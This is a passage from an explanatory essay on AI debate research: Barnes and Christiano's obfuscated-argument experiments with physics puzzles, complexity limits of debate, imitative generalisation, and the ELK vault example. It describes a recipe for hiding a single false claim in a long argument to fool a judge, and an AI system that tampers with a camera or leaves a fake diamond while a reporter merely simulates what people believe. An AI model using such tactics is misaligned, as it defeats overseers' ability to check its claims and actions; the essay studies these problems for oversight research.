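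The debater then repeats the procedure for whichever part the opponent challenges.

For a simple example outside physics, suppose both debaters know from a reliable chronicle that a town finished its church five years before its bridge. The chronicle gives no dates, and they otherwise know only that both buildings date from between 1300 and 1500. The dishonest debater has to argue that the bridge is older, and claims that the town finished the bridge before 1400 and the church after.

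If both claims were true, the bridge would be older. If both buildings date from the 1300s, the claim about the church is false, and if both date from the 1400s, the claim about the bridge is false. The honest debater knows which building came first but not when the town built them, so the debater has to guess which claim to attack.

Suppose the honest debater attacks the claim about the bridge. The dishonest debater, who doesn't know whether that claim is true, supports it with two more: the stone came from a quarry that closed in 1400, and a bridge made of that stone must be older than 1400. If the bridge is that old, both claims are probably true. If it is newer, either the first is false because the stone came from somewhere else, or the second is false because the builders reused old stone. When the two are about equally likely, the honest debater has to guess again which claim is false.

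The 50% in the recipe forces these guesses. The honest debater would attack the claim about the quarry if a newer bridge's stone almost certainly came from somewhere else, or the step from the quarry to the date if builders nearly always reused old stone.

The sub-claim also has to help the dishonest debater. Nobody would challenge the claim that the bridge is made of stone, but it isn't evidence of the bridge's age. If the stone came from a quarry that closed in 1400, it is fairly easy to argue that the bridge was built before then.

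A wrong guess by the honest debater helps the dishonest one. If the honest debater attacks the step from the quarry to the date, the debate continues on the assumption that the stone came from the quarry. If it actually came from somewhere else, the dishonest debater can rely on that false assumption. Barnes and Christiano expected that after many rounds the dishonest debater would either be defending a true claim or have collected enough relevant false assumptions to defend one more false claim easily.

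### The recipe in formal logic

"About 50%" and "probably true" don't specify how many false claims the finished argument will contain, so Barnes and Christiano worked out a version in formal logic that always contains exactly one.

The statement "*A* implies *F*", written *A* ⇒ *F*, is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. So if *A* is false, the implication is true, whatever *F* is.

The dishonest debater wants to defend *F*, which both debaters know is false. The debater chooses a proposition *A* that, as far as either of them can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

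- (1) *A*
- (2) *A* ⇒ *F*

If both claims were true, *F* would be true too. But *F* is false, so exactly one of them is false: claim 2 if *A* is true, and claim 1 if *A* is false.

The opponent may challenge either claim, so the dishonest debater needs a way to defend both. For this, the debater chooses two more propositions with a 50% chance of being true, *B* for the first claim and *C* for the second:

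- (1.1) *B* ⇒ *A*
- (1.2) (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*
- (2.1) *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)
- (2.2) (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together prove *A*, because 1.2 is the claim that *A* follows from 1.1. Claim 1.2 is equivalent to "if *B* is false, *A* is true", so the debater is arguing by cases that *A* is true whether *B* is true or false. Claims 2.1 and 2.2 prove *A* ⇒ *F* in the same way, using *C*.

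Suppose *A* is true. Then 1.1 and 1.2 are both true, because an implication with a true conclusion can't be false. But *A* ⇒ *F* is false, so one of its two cases must be false. That case is 2.1 if *C* is true and 2.2 if *C* is false, and the other case is true.

Now suppose *A* is false. Then *A* ⇒ *F* is true, and so are 2.1 and 2.2. Exactly one of the two cases for *A* is false. It is 1.1 if *B* is true and 1.2 if *B* is false.

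| *A* | *B* | *C* | The only false claim | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | True | 2.1 | 1/4 |
| True | True or false | False | 2.2 | 1/4 |
| False | True | True or false | 1.1 | 1/4 |
| False | False | True or false | 1.2 | 1/4 |

The chances in the table hold if *A*, *B* and *C* are like three separate coin tosses. An honest debater who doesn't know how any of them landed has no reason to prefer one of the four claims to another.

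The dishonest debater can't safely support *A* in the same way as *F*, with the two claims *B* and *B* ⇒ *A*, because it doesn't know whether *A* is true. Even if *A* is true, *B* would be false half the time, so true claims would often be given false support. In a long argument built this way, about a third of the leaves would be false, and an honest debater could find one by picking a few at random. The recipe therefore requires a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer it supports is right. *F* doesn't need this precaution because the debater already knows that *F* is false.

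### One false leaf in 1,024

The dishonest debater can keep dividing claims in the same way. A true claim always divides into two true claims, and a false claim into one true and one false, so the bottom of the tree always has only one false claim. After *d* rounds the tree has 2^*d* leaves, and an honest debater who chooses at random has a 1 in 2^*d* chance of reaching the false one. With ten rounds, the chance is 1 in 1,024, and the honest debater would need 710 debates to have an even chance of finding the false leaf at least once.

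Real debaters would probably have some sense of which claim was weaker. The table shows how often they would reach the false leaf if their guess in each round had a 50%, 90% or 99% chance of being right.

| Rounds | Leaves | 50% right | 90% right | 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 12% | 82% |

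An honest debater who had a 90% chance of guessing right in each round would still lose most ten-round debates. The team wanted debate to expose the lie 90% of the time, which would require the debater to have about a 99% chance of guessing right in each round.

Fewer rounds are enough if the dishonest debater divides each claim into more parts. With ten sub-claims in each round, one of them false, three rounds of random choices would reach the false leaf in one debate out of a thousand.

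As in the counting debate, building the argument takes much less work than checking it. A complete tree with ten rounds of two-way splits uses 1,023 different propositions, one for each split. But the debate follows only one path, so the dishonest debater needs to come up with only ten.

The leaves of a real debate should be simple enough for a layperson to judge, but those in the logical version are no easier to judge than the claims they are meant to support. All four of the claims above mention *A*, and two still mention *F*. The logical version also assumes a supply of propositions whose truth neither debater knows. It proves that an argument can grow without limit while containing a single flaw, but not that physics, or any other subject, provides enough suitable claims to build one. To build one in a real debate, the dishonest debater has to follow the recipe with real claims that sound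 relevant and honest.

### Why cross-examination does not help

Cross-examination was meant to make dishonest debaters commit to one version of their argument. Barnes and colleagues had written in February that the honest debater could then "easily zoom in on the flaw".

The dishonest debater can commit to a single version of an obfuscated argument and lose nothing. In the bridge debate, the honest debater could ask ten copies whether "finished" refers to the day the builders laid the last stone or the day the bridge opened. All ten could give the same answer, and the honest debater still wouldn't know whether the town finished the bridge before 1400. In the RSA-2048 debate there is hardly anything to clarify, because *X* is a number and "no prime factor less than *X*" has only one meaning.

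Asking the copies which claim is false wouldn't help either. The debater who switched between two meanings of "the iceberg" knew which part of the argument was weak and was hiding it. Here, the copies know only that the conclusion is false, which the honest debater also knows. The copies can all deny this without contradicting one another, and even a copy that decided to tell the truth could only guess where the flaw was.

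The honest debater could also use cross-examination to get the whole argument in advance, by asking an early copy of the dishonest debater how it would support each claim, then each supporting claim, and so on. This would stop the dishonest debater from adapting the argument to the honest debater's choices, but an obfuscated argument doesn't depend on adapting. In the logical version, the dishonest debater could write down every proposition before the debate began. Someone would still have to find the one false leaf among more than a million in a 20-round argument.

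## Why the judge could not tell the two kinds of argument apart

Obfuscated arguments would do little harm if a judge could recognise and reject them without finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish them from honest arguments. They built dishonest argument trees for three of their physics puzzles and partial honest trees for two, then compared them. Each feature they considered in the dishonest trees could also occur in an honest one.

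### Three dishonest trees

The three puzzles were about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could have built such a tree for every physics question they had been studying. They published the trees as linked diagrams. Some of the update's links no longer work, but its instructions for reading the trees and several remarks about them survive.

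Each node of a tree is a question with two answers, the honest debater's (H) and the dishonest debater's (D). The nodes below it are smaller questions, whose D answers should together show that D is the best answer to the question above. The tree has a flaw if the D answers fail to show this at some node, or if any D answer is obviously worse than the H answer to the same question.

In one tree, answering yes to the first two questions was supposed to show that "It speeds up" was right. This answer makes no sense for an iceberg but fits the train puzzle. In the version that a student posted on Physics Forums, a streetcar coasts without friction around a large circular track and then switches to a small one, and the question is whether its speed is then greater, less or unchanged. This seems to be the puzzle called "Switch" in *Thinking Physics*. An answer key from the University of California,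 Santa Barbara gives the answer to "Switch" as *c*, which is "unchanged" in the student's list.

The wrong answer is tempting because a spinning skater turns faster after pulling in her arms. A small dishonest tree (an illustration, not one from the experiments) could use two questions:

1. Does the streetcar keep the same angular momentum when it changes tracks? Yes.
2. Must an object with the same mass and angular momentum move faster on a smaller circle? Yes.

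Suppose the streetcar travels at 10 metres per second on a circle with a radius of 50 metres, then moves to one with a radius of 25. The rails push the car only sideways, which turns it without speeding it up, so it continues at 10 metres per second. By this argument, though, its speed should double to 20 metres per second, which would give it four times its original energy of motion with no engine to supply the difference.

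The mistake is in the first answer. Angular momentum depends on the point you measure it from, and the argument uses the centre of one circle before the switch and the centre of the other afterwards. The user riddle_me_phys asked about the puzzle in *Linear speed of car coasting on two tracks*, where the participants agreed that the speed does not change and discussed why the reference point matters.

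A physicist would find this mistake quickly, so the example is too small to count as an obfuscated argument. In Barnes and Christiano's trees, it was unclear at every early branch which half contained the mistake. They saw no easier way to find it than looking at every node.

Two claims can confuse someone still learning the subject. According to 15ongm, a teacher had said that the track does work on the train as it changes circles, and that conservation of momentum doesn't apply. The second claim is reasonable, but the first is false for a frictionless track that pushes only sideways. 15ongm thought the speed was probably unchanged but was still confused about how to solve the problem.

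A dishonest debater can also exploit the ball-on-a-string problem, because the answer depends on how the string gets shorter. If someone pulls it in through a hole at the centre of the circle, the pull does work on the ball, and halving the radius doubles the speed. If the string instead winds around a pole, it always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion, so the speed stays the same. A claim that is true in one case can sound just as plausible in the other. A reader of the update called the puzzle the "ball-attached-to-a-pole example", so the team probably used the pole version.

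The same reader found the honest debater's answers in that tree odd, because the probabilities were what you would expect from somebody who knew only that the conclusion was false and doubted every part of the argument equally. If an argument has thirty claims and exactly one is false, such a person would give each claim about a 97% chance (29/30) of being true. The honest debater understood the physics, but this made no visible difference to the answers.

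The reader also asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw, and was told that the team had not tested this systematically. Barnes later acknowledged that the team's evidence was informal.

### Honest trees of thirty nodes

Barnes and Christiano began honest trees for "Switch" and for "Three bergs", the three-iceberg puzzle. The "Switch" tree already had about thirty nodes when they had expanded less than half of it, although the answer seems to need only one line: nothing adds or removes energy from the streetcar, so its speed stays the same.

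A physicist would accept that line, but a layperson could ask why the rails add no energy, why a sideways push doesn't change the car's speed, and why the skater speeds up if the streetcar doesn't. Each answer uses ideas that may also need explaining. The honest debater has to be ready to defend all of them, because the next round might focus on any one of them.

The two sides disagreed very little about the leaves of the "Switch" tree. Their largest disagreement was over a claim that the honest debater considered about 100% certain and the dishonest debater considered 96% likely. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to prefer the honest answers, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

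The logarithmic score roughly explains this high requirement. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. If the claim is true, the honest debater scores about 0.04 nats more, but if it is false, the honest debater scores about 3.69 nats less. The honest debater's number has a higher expected score only if the chance that the claim is true is above 98.9%. If the honest debater says 99.99%, this threshold rises to 99.3%. A judge who is 98% sure of a true claim should choose the dishonest debater's number in either case. The team had also selected judges who got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they had little reason to be 99% sure of most physics claims.

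The small difference between 96% and 100% adds up over a long argument. In the table, an argument is a series of independent steps that all have to be right.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 30 are right | Chance that all 60 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 29% | 9% |
| 99% | 74% | 55% |
| 99.65% | 90% | 81% |
| 99.82% | 95% | 90% |

A dishonest debater who gives each of thirty true steps a 96% chance of being correct implies that the whole argument is probably wrong, without calling any one step unlikely. A judge who is 99% sure of each step should be only 74% sure of the conclusion, and would have to be about 99.65% sure of each step to be 90% sure of the conclusion. These figures are rough, because the steps of a real argument are not independent and some nodes only combine the answers below them. But the "Switch" tree was less than half expanded, so the complete argument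 would have had more places to go wrong.

An expert can be sure of an answer without being able to produce an argument this reliable. Barnes and Christiano thought experts could justifiably be 90% confident about far more questions than they could explain well enough, in a reasonable time, to justify the same confidence in a layperson. Experts use concepts that make their reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts from experience without being able to derive them from simpler principles.

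A more immediate problem with the honest tree for "Three bergs" was that only one branch had reached a leaf, even though the tree had more than twenty nodes. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had had to decide the ninth node, because whoever wrote it had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. To repair the argument, the honest debater would have had to discuss all the forces on the iceberg: gravity and the upward push of both the water and the air. neorich had overlooked the push of the air when trying to understand the same puzzle.

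The honest debater was right about the icebergs but could still have lost by building the argument badly, so a weak node is not reliable evidence that the debater who wrote it is lying.

### What the judge sees

A judge can confuse an honest argument with an obfuscated one only if the honest argument is so long that a random search is unlikely to find a flaw, and depends on so many steps that even a few flaws could make it fail.

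| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is true | The conclusion is false |
| What the defender tells the judge | A flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument | A flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument |
| What the critic tells the judge | A flaw is too likely to trust the argument | A flaw is too likely to trust the argument |
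| Can the critic point to a flaw? | No | No |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is correct | It is almost always correct |

The judge can't see the first row, and the next three rows are the same for both arguments. The only difference the judge can observe is how often a step is wrong, and checking a few steps reveals very little about that.

Suppose the judge initially thinks that an argument of thirty steps is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false step. The judge checks a random step and finds it correct. A sound argument would always pass this check, and a flawed one would pass it 29 times out of 30. The chance that the argument is flawed therefore drops only from 50% to 49.2%. To become 90% sure that the argument is sound, the judge would have to check 27 of the 30 steps and find them all correct.

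With a thousand steps, the judge would have to check 889 of them to reach the same confidence. Debate was supposed to avoid all this checking by having the opponent choose which part the judge sees. But an opponent who doesn't know where the flaw is can do little better than choose at random.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that they could reliably tell the two kinds of argument apart only by checking enough steps of the honest one to rule out a mistake. They pointed out that if this were feasible, a complicated debate would be unnecessary. Both debaters could instead write out their entire arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws.

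Amplification has a similar problem, even though it has no dishonest debater. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question into sub-questions that includes some the model can't answer. In the pipe puzzle, for example, the question might be split into whether the pressure is higher in one pipe and whether higher pressure makes water squirt farther. Both sub-questions seem sensible, but a model that wrongly answers yes to the second will conclude that the jets are unequal. The overseer can't always tell this split from a good one without going through the whole tree of sub-questions.

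### The same tactic in free-text debates

Debaters could also use obfuscated arguments in free-text debates, so Barnes and Christiano did not think the problem came from the February rules, which divided arguments into small claims. They linked to one free-text debate in which each debater in turn explained an argument while the other questioned parts of it, and to two in which the sides just exchanged messages.

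It was less clear how much a long argument with a hidden flaw helped in these debates, because a dishonest debater could also mislead the judge through evasion and ambiguity. This was especially hard to tell in the two debates without assigned roles, where the dishonest debater had the most freedom to disrupt the discussion. The examples show that people can use the tactic in ordinary conversation, but they are weak evidence that it wins debates there. Its effect was easier to see under the later rules, which closed off many of the older tactics.

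### Looking for a sign of dishonesty

The judge may not be able to spot an obfuscated argument by checking whether it explains how the debater came to believe its conclusion, because an honest argument may not explain this either. In the experiments, the dishonest debater didn't believe the conclusion and had made up the argument to support it. But the physicist who solved the streetcar puzzle in one line did not work through thirty nodes to reach the answer. To argue honestly for that answer in a debate, the physicist has to justify the shortcuts or present the argument without them, and either way the judge sees something quite different from the original reasoning.

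The length of an argument didn't help the judge either, because the honest trees were also long, and a mistake in any one of their many nodes could make them fail.

The judge also cannot assume that a capable opponent would have found any real mistake by now. Barnes and Christiano noted that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood did not point out the flaw until 1890. The theorem was true, so the case also shows that a flawed argument can have a correct conclusion.

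### Writing the whole argument first

One reader proposed that each debater write a detailed argument before the debate, in language the judge can understand. The debaters would then read each other's arguments and quote short passages to the judge. If the honest debater quoted a statement and said that nothing supported it, the dishonest debater would have to quote the supporting sentences. The reader expected that the honest debater would always find a contradiction or an unsupported statement.

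The reply in the comments was that this works if the whole argument is short enough to write down. This was also close to how the team imagined running debates in practice. A tree of thirty or even a hundred nodes fits on a few pages, and an honest debater with enough time can look at every node. The physics trees do not rule out this solution, but they are much smaller than the arguments debate was meant to handle.

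In an ordinary debate with twenty rounds, the debaters write only about twenty short exchanges. If each claim splits in two, the full tree has more than a million leaves. At forty words each, the leaves alone would take about 42 million words, and a model writing 100 words per second would need almost five days to write them. With a hundred rounds, the tree would have more than 10³⁰ leaves, too many for any computer to write.

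In complexity theory terms, debaters who can write only a polynomial amount of text before the debate are limited to MA, whereas the team had originally hoped to reach PSPACE. MA is the class of problems for which a fast checker that may toss coins can verify a written proof with high probability. Such a checker can verify a great deal, but only if someone can find the proof and write it down.

Another commenter doubted that comparing arguments step by step would resolve most real disagreements. The commenter argued that people with opposing worldviews hold nearly self-consistent beliefs and can defend each mistaken one by appealing to the others, so they may never agree on whether a particular step is valid. The physics debates avoided this difficulty because both debaters knew the right answer, and one had agreed to argue against it.

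### Arguing about whether an argument is suspicious

The reader who had studied the ball-on-a-string tree suggested a second debate about whether the dishonest side's argument was obfuscated. The honest debater would only need to convince the judge that the argument looked like one built to hide a flaw, without knowing where the flaw was. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step.

Barnes suggested similar protections when she discussed misleading persuasion more generally with Filan. Debaters could argue about whether a claim relied on a dubious tactic, people other than the judges could watch for anything suspicious, and the rules could ban certain styles of argument. Banning a style works best when the style is easy to recognise, as it was in the RSA-2048 example.

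The physics arguments had no such obvious feature. Barnes told Filan that an argument in mechanics might strike her as "a bit fishy" because arguments about energy are generally simpler than arguments about forces and motion. That hint would help with the streetcar puzzle, where energy gives the answer at once and angular momentum leads to confusion. But a rule against arguments about forces would also exclude the honest explanation of the three icebergs, which has to discuss gravity and the upward push of both water and air.

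Barnes said that in a subject she did not know, such as quantum physics, she would have no idea which ways of arguing were reasonable. The judges were in much the same position in mechanics. An obfuscated argument can therefore succeed even when an expert finds it suspicious, if the expert cannot explain why to the judge.

In a second debate, the honest debater might have to say something like "I've solved many physics problems, and this way of approaching one usually gets messy." That may be good evidence, but it comes from working through many problems, most of which the lay judge has never seen, so the judge can't check it by looking at one small claim. A dishonest debater can also say the same about a sound argument.

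## From debate to eliciting latent knowledge, 2020–2021

Barnes and Christiano came to think that much of their trouble with debate arose because some knowledge comes from experience, which is hard to lay out as a chain of small claims. A physicist might distrust an argument, for example, because similar ones have turned out badly. The pair's working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step about what follows from what, as in logic or a calculation. The other is to learn patterns from data and apply them to new cases. Debate checks steps, so it helps much less when a model's answer rests only on a pattern that held throughout its training.

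### Which arguments a judge can still trust

Barnes and Christiano had hoped this difference would not matter much, because debaters could explain a model's shortcuts to the judge one part at a time. Obfuscated arguments spoiled this plan, because seeing a few parts can reassure the judge only if the opponent knows which parts to show.

They concluded that without such an opponent, a judge can trust an argument only if checking random branches would probably expose a flaw. This holds if the argument is small, or if it is robust, meaning that it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20 at random. If a single false step ruins the argument, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when 100 steps are false, the judge has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them.

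Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument small or robust enough. Some researchers who stayed with debate looked for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws. Another option was to look for reasons to trust what a model has learned from its data, without defending each answer in a debate. Barnes and Christiano were already thinking about how to do that by December 2020.

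Barnes gave Filan an example of knowledge that debate handles badly. One debater says a physics problem is easier to get right by thinking about energy than about forces. The debater has no logical argument for this, only the experience of trying many problems both ways. The opponent claims to have tried many problems too, and to have done better with forces.

The two could settle this in the same way as the debate about counting primes only if they remembered how every past problem turned out. The first debater might then say that energy gave the right answer in 800 out of 1,000 problems, 410 of them in the first half and 390 in the second. The opponent would challenge one half, the debater would divide it again, and eventually the judge would look at a single problem. But a physicist remembers the lesson and forgets most of the problems, and training adjusts a model's internal settings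 without keeping a list of the examples that favoured each adjustment. Both debaters would therefore have to guess which half of the count was wrong, like the debaters who had only estimates for their 1,024 blocks.

Barnes saw one reason to hope that machines would do better than people here, though she had no experimental evidence for it. People may be bad at explaining their intuitions because they have seldom needed to, whereas training by debate would reward a model for keeping its reasoning in a form it could explain.

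An expert's intuitions may also not help find the flaw in an argument built from other concepts. In the streetcar puzzle, for example, thinking about energy doesn't reveal which claim about angular momentum is false. Barnes and Christiano expected the same problem for a model whose concepts let it answer a question quickly. Even if some arguments matched the model's concepts well enough that it could find any flaw in them, it would still have to convince the judge that it could, and its reasons might again come from experience.

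### What debaters with limited computing power can settle

The theoretical results had depended on the opponent in a similar way. In Irving and colleagues' formula, the first player's evidence *x* had to hold up against every possible reply *y*. This assumes the opponent will find a reply that defeats *x* if one exists. A real opponent has limited computing power and may miss that reply.

In the worst case, the opponent has no idea where the flaw is and can only choose a branch at random. Barnes pointed out that tossing a coin would then do just as well, so one model could present the argument and chance could decide which part to check. Replacing the opponent's reply *y* with a series of coin tosses *r*, and the player's moves with a single written proof *w*, gives two conditions:

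- If the answer to the question is yes, there is a proof *w* that the judge accepts with a probability of at least 2/3.
- If the answer is no, the judge accepts any proof *w* with a probability of at most 1/3.

In both conditions, the probability is over the coin tosses *r*. The judge must finish in polynomial time, so the proof's length must be at most polynomial in the length of the question. The problems for which such a judge exists make up the class MA. The letters stand for Merlin, a wizard who can find any proof but can't be trusted, and Arthur, a king with ordinary powers who checks the proof. The exact values 2/3 and 1/3 don't matter, because Arthur can repeat his check with new coin tosses. If he does so 101 times and goes with the majority, he will be wrong less than once in a thousand cases.

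| Debaters' computing power | Cross-examination | What debate can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | No | PSPACE |
| Unlimited | Yes | NEXP |
| Polynomial | Either | MA, according to Barnes and Christiano |

MA includes everything in NP, because Arthur can ignore his coins and check the proof. Many theorists suspect that it includes nothing else. If so, an opponent who can't find flaws adds almost nothing to what the judge could decide by checking a single written proof. Real debaters may do even worse because they have to find the proof themselves and, unlike Merlin, have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano write that when the honest debater is limited, the judge can trust essentially only what that debater's own computing resources can verify.

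They acknowledged that complaining about MA might seem academic, but they believed that the same limitation had caused serious problems in the human debates. The mathematics was also unfinished. Barnes told Filan that the equivalence with coin tosses is fairly obvious when every step of an argument has to be true, but less clear when an argument offers alternatives, such as "your passport will arrive in time, by the fast service or through the embassy". A false claim about the embassy does no harm if the fast service works. She had found the proofs "a bit of a headache" and given up on them, and was still not sure that the team had got everything right.

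### A rulebook that people find plausible

In July 2020, Christiano described an idea for checking pattern knowledge, which he called "learning the prior" and Barnes later called imitative generalisation. People and models would go through the data once and write a record of what they learned from it, rather than going back over the data whenever a debate depended on experience. In the physics example, the record might include a line about which problems are best approached using energy, and a debater could quote it.

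Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) explains the method using the example of labelling pictures of dogs by breed. The human labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. They have a set of labelled pictures, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. They need to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass.

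An ordinary image classifier could fit the labelled pictures equally well by learning that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. If it learns the second rule, which detects snow, it will get the huskies on grass wrong. People would think that rule absurd without seeing any pictures, and imitative generalisation uses their judgement.

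The method searches for a set of instructions, *z*, such as a short guide to the breeds. It looks for the *z* with the highest value of

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Here, *P*(*z*) is the prior, which is how likely people think the instructions *z* are before seeing the data. *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the likelihood, the probability that people following the instructions would give picture *x* its correct label *y*. The sum covers every picture in the labelled set. Bayes' rule for updating beliefs multiplies a prior by a likelihood, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

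To see how the two parts interact, suppose there are 100 labelled huskies and the guides differ only in what they say about huskies. (The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.)

| Rule for recognising a husky | Prior | Chance of the right label, per picture | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | 95% | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| Has snow under it | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | −11.5 | −5.1 | −16.6 |
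| Looks like a wolf, but the wording is vague | 1 in 100 | 85% | −4.6 | −16.3 | −20.9 |

The first two rules fit the pictures equally well, so the human prior decides between them and favors the sensible one. But if a sensible rule is worded so vaguely that people mistake some huskies for other breeds, it loses to the rule based on snow. The method therefore depends on finding a way to state what can be learned from the data clearly enough for people to use it.

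People can't assess every guide that the search might consider, so models do most of the work:

1. People compare pairs of guides and say which is more plausible, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People judge how well a label fits a picture, given a guide, and another model learns to predict those judgements too.
3. The search uses both models to look for the best guide. As it reaches new kinds of guide, people provide more judgements and the models train again.
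4. People use the winning guide to label some of the pictures in the second set, and a final model learns to label the rest.

At every stage, the models only imitate people on cases similar to those they trained on. People use the guide to generalize from snow to grass. If the search and the imitation were both perfect, the result should be roughly what a person would say after studying all the data.

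The difficulty is how to write down *z*. It must be able to hold everything a neural network could learn, be easy to improve by automatic search, and be understandable to people. Plain text is the easiest to understand, but a text containing everything a vision system has learned would be enormous. Debate or amplification might help people navigate it. Searching for a better text would still be hard, because training a neural network means making tiny adjustments to numbers, and there is no obvious equivalent for sentences. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes doubted, for example, that anyone could write useful instructions for predicting how a protein folds.

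Another possibility is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that one neuron responds to dogs' ears and another to huskies. Barnes imagined a blind person trying to label the pictures. With text alone, this person would have to work through the image pixel by pixel, but with labelled detectors for ears, tails and fur, they could name the breed from the detectors that were active. Somebody would have to check that the notes were true, because a snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on the training pictures. People might notice that it took no input from the detectors for ears or fur and reject the note as implausible. Nobody knows how well this kind of checking would work for a network that does something less familiar than recognising dogs.

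A rulebook could also consist of the instruction "Copy whatever this neural network says." It would fit the data perfectly, but people would learn nothing from it and would be back to trusting the network blindly. They can give this instruction a low prior, but they should reject it only when a clearer rulebook can replace it, and Barnes didn't know how to represent knowledge so that the search would reliably find the clearer one. She said this was close to the central problem of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. She described imitative generalisation as a research proposal and told Filan that the team had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work as it stood.

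### The vault and the two reporters

In December 2021, Christiano returned to the question of how to find out what a model knows, without starting from debate. By then he was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he had founded. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that it uses to make predictions but that people can't check. Ajeya Cotra worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and Mark Xu had been one of the debaters in the OpenAI experiments.

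Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. It has a camera, and an AI system controls its many mechanical devices. The system contains a predictor that uses the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system tests many sequences on the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One that looks good might stop a thief, or it might replace the diamond with a convincing fake or put a picture in front of the camera. More cameras would help for a time, but the system would search for ways to get past the new cameras, and people would have to keep up.

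The predictor must in some sense have information about the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond. Christiano and his co-authors therefore wanted to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People could train the reporter on simple cases where they were sure of the answer, then use it on complicated ones.

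A reporter could do well in training in two ways. A direct translator converts the predictor's latent knowledge into terms that people use. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in the robber's bag or abroad. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and gives the matching answer. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

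| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery fails | A diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A robber openly takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | A diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

Only the first two situations can appear in the training data with reliable labels, and both reporters answer them correctly. They give different answers about the perfect fake, the one case where the owner needs a reporter's answer. As with the huskies on snow, two rules agree on everything people can label and disagree elsewhere.

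Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and get 20 of them wrong. A human simulator can match all 10,000 answers, while a direct translator will answer those 20 questions correctly and get a lower score as a result. Christiano and colleagues assumed perfect labels, because even then they could find no guarantee that training would produce the translator.

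They looked for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a reporter that gives clearly wrong answers despite having the information to answer correctly. They judged methods by the worst case because a method that works on systems with human-level ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

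For example, a builder might have one person operate the vault and try to fool another. The operator can label the result correctly even if the observer is deceived. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, while the observer considers only three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer will make mistakes and lose points, but one that imitates a more thorough person, who considers all hundred, will make none. That reporter still reports only what such a person could work out from the video, so it will miss tampering that exploits something no person would think of.

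### Why help from debate was not enough

The builder next proposed using debate, amplification or some other form of AI assistance to teach the people what the AI system had discovered about the world, so that they could recognise more kinds of tampering. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this would not solve the problem in the worst case either, even with every other known weakness of these methods fixed.

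Their reason was that an AI assistant that could explain everything the vault system knew might take far more computing power to train than the vault system itself. The assistant would have to do something like science, turning patterns into explanations that people understand. They compared a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, and that might well need much more computing power. In some fields, the best way to make predictions might be to train a large network that nobody understands.

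"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sought a solution that cost only a little more than the unsafe system it would replace. Within that limit, people would learn only some of what the AI guarding the vault knew. If the reporter, a model trained to answer questions about the vault, imitated these people, it would answer every training question correctly but miss tampering that depended on what they hadn't learned.

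*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, a blog post from August 2022, questioned how much this objection proves. Its writer had expected a flaw in principle but found only that debate might need a lot of computing power. The writer argued that someone protecting a diamond has no competitors to keep up with and could pay for a better reporter. The writer also suggested using debate to train the vault system itself, so that debaters would argue over each plan before the system carried it out.

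The point about the diamond is fair, but the vault represents systems that competing companies and governments would build. Christiano and colleagues worried that if choosing plans nobody understands proved effective, somebody would do it despite the risks. The writer guessed that they had something like this in mind. Training the vault system by debate is a more substantial alternative, but it would restrict the system to plans that a debater could justify to a judge. An obfuscated argument could also support a bad plan as easily as a wrong answer about a streetcar.

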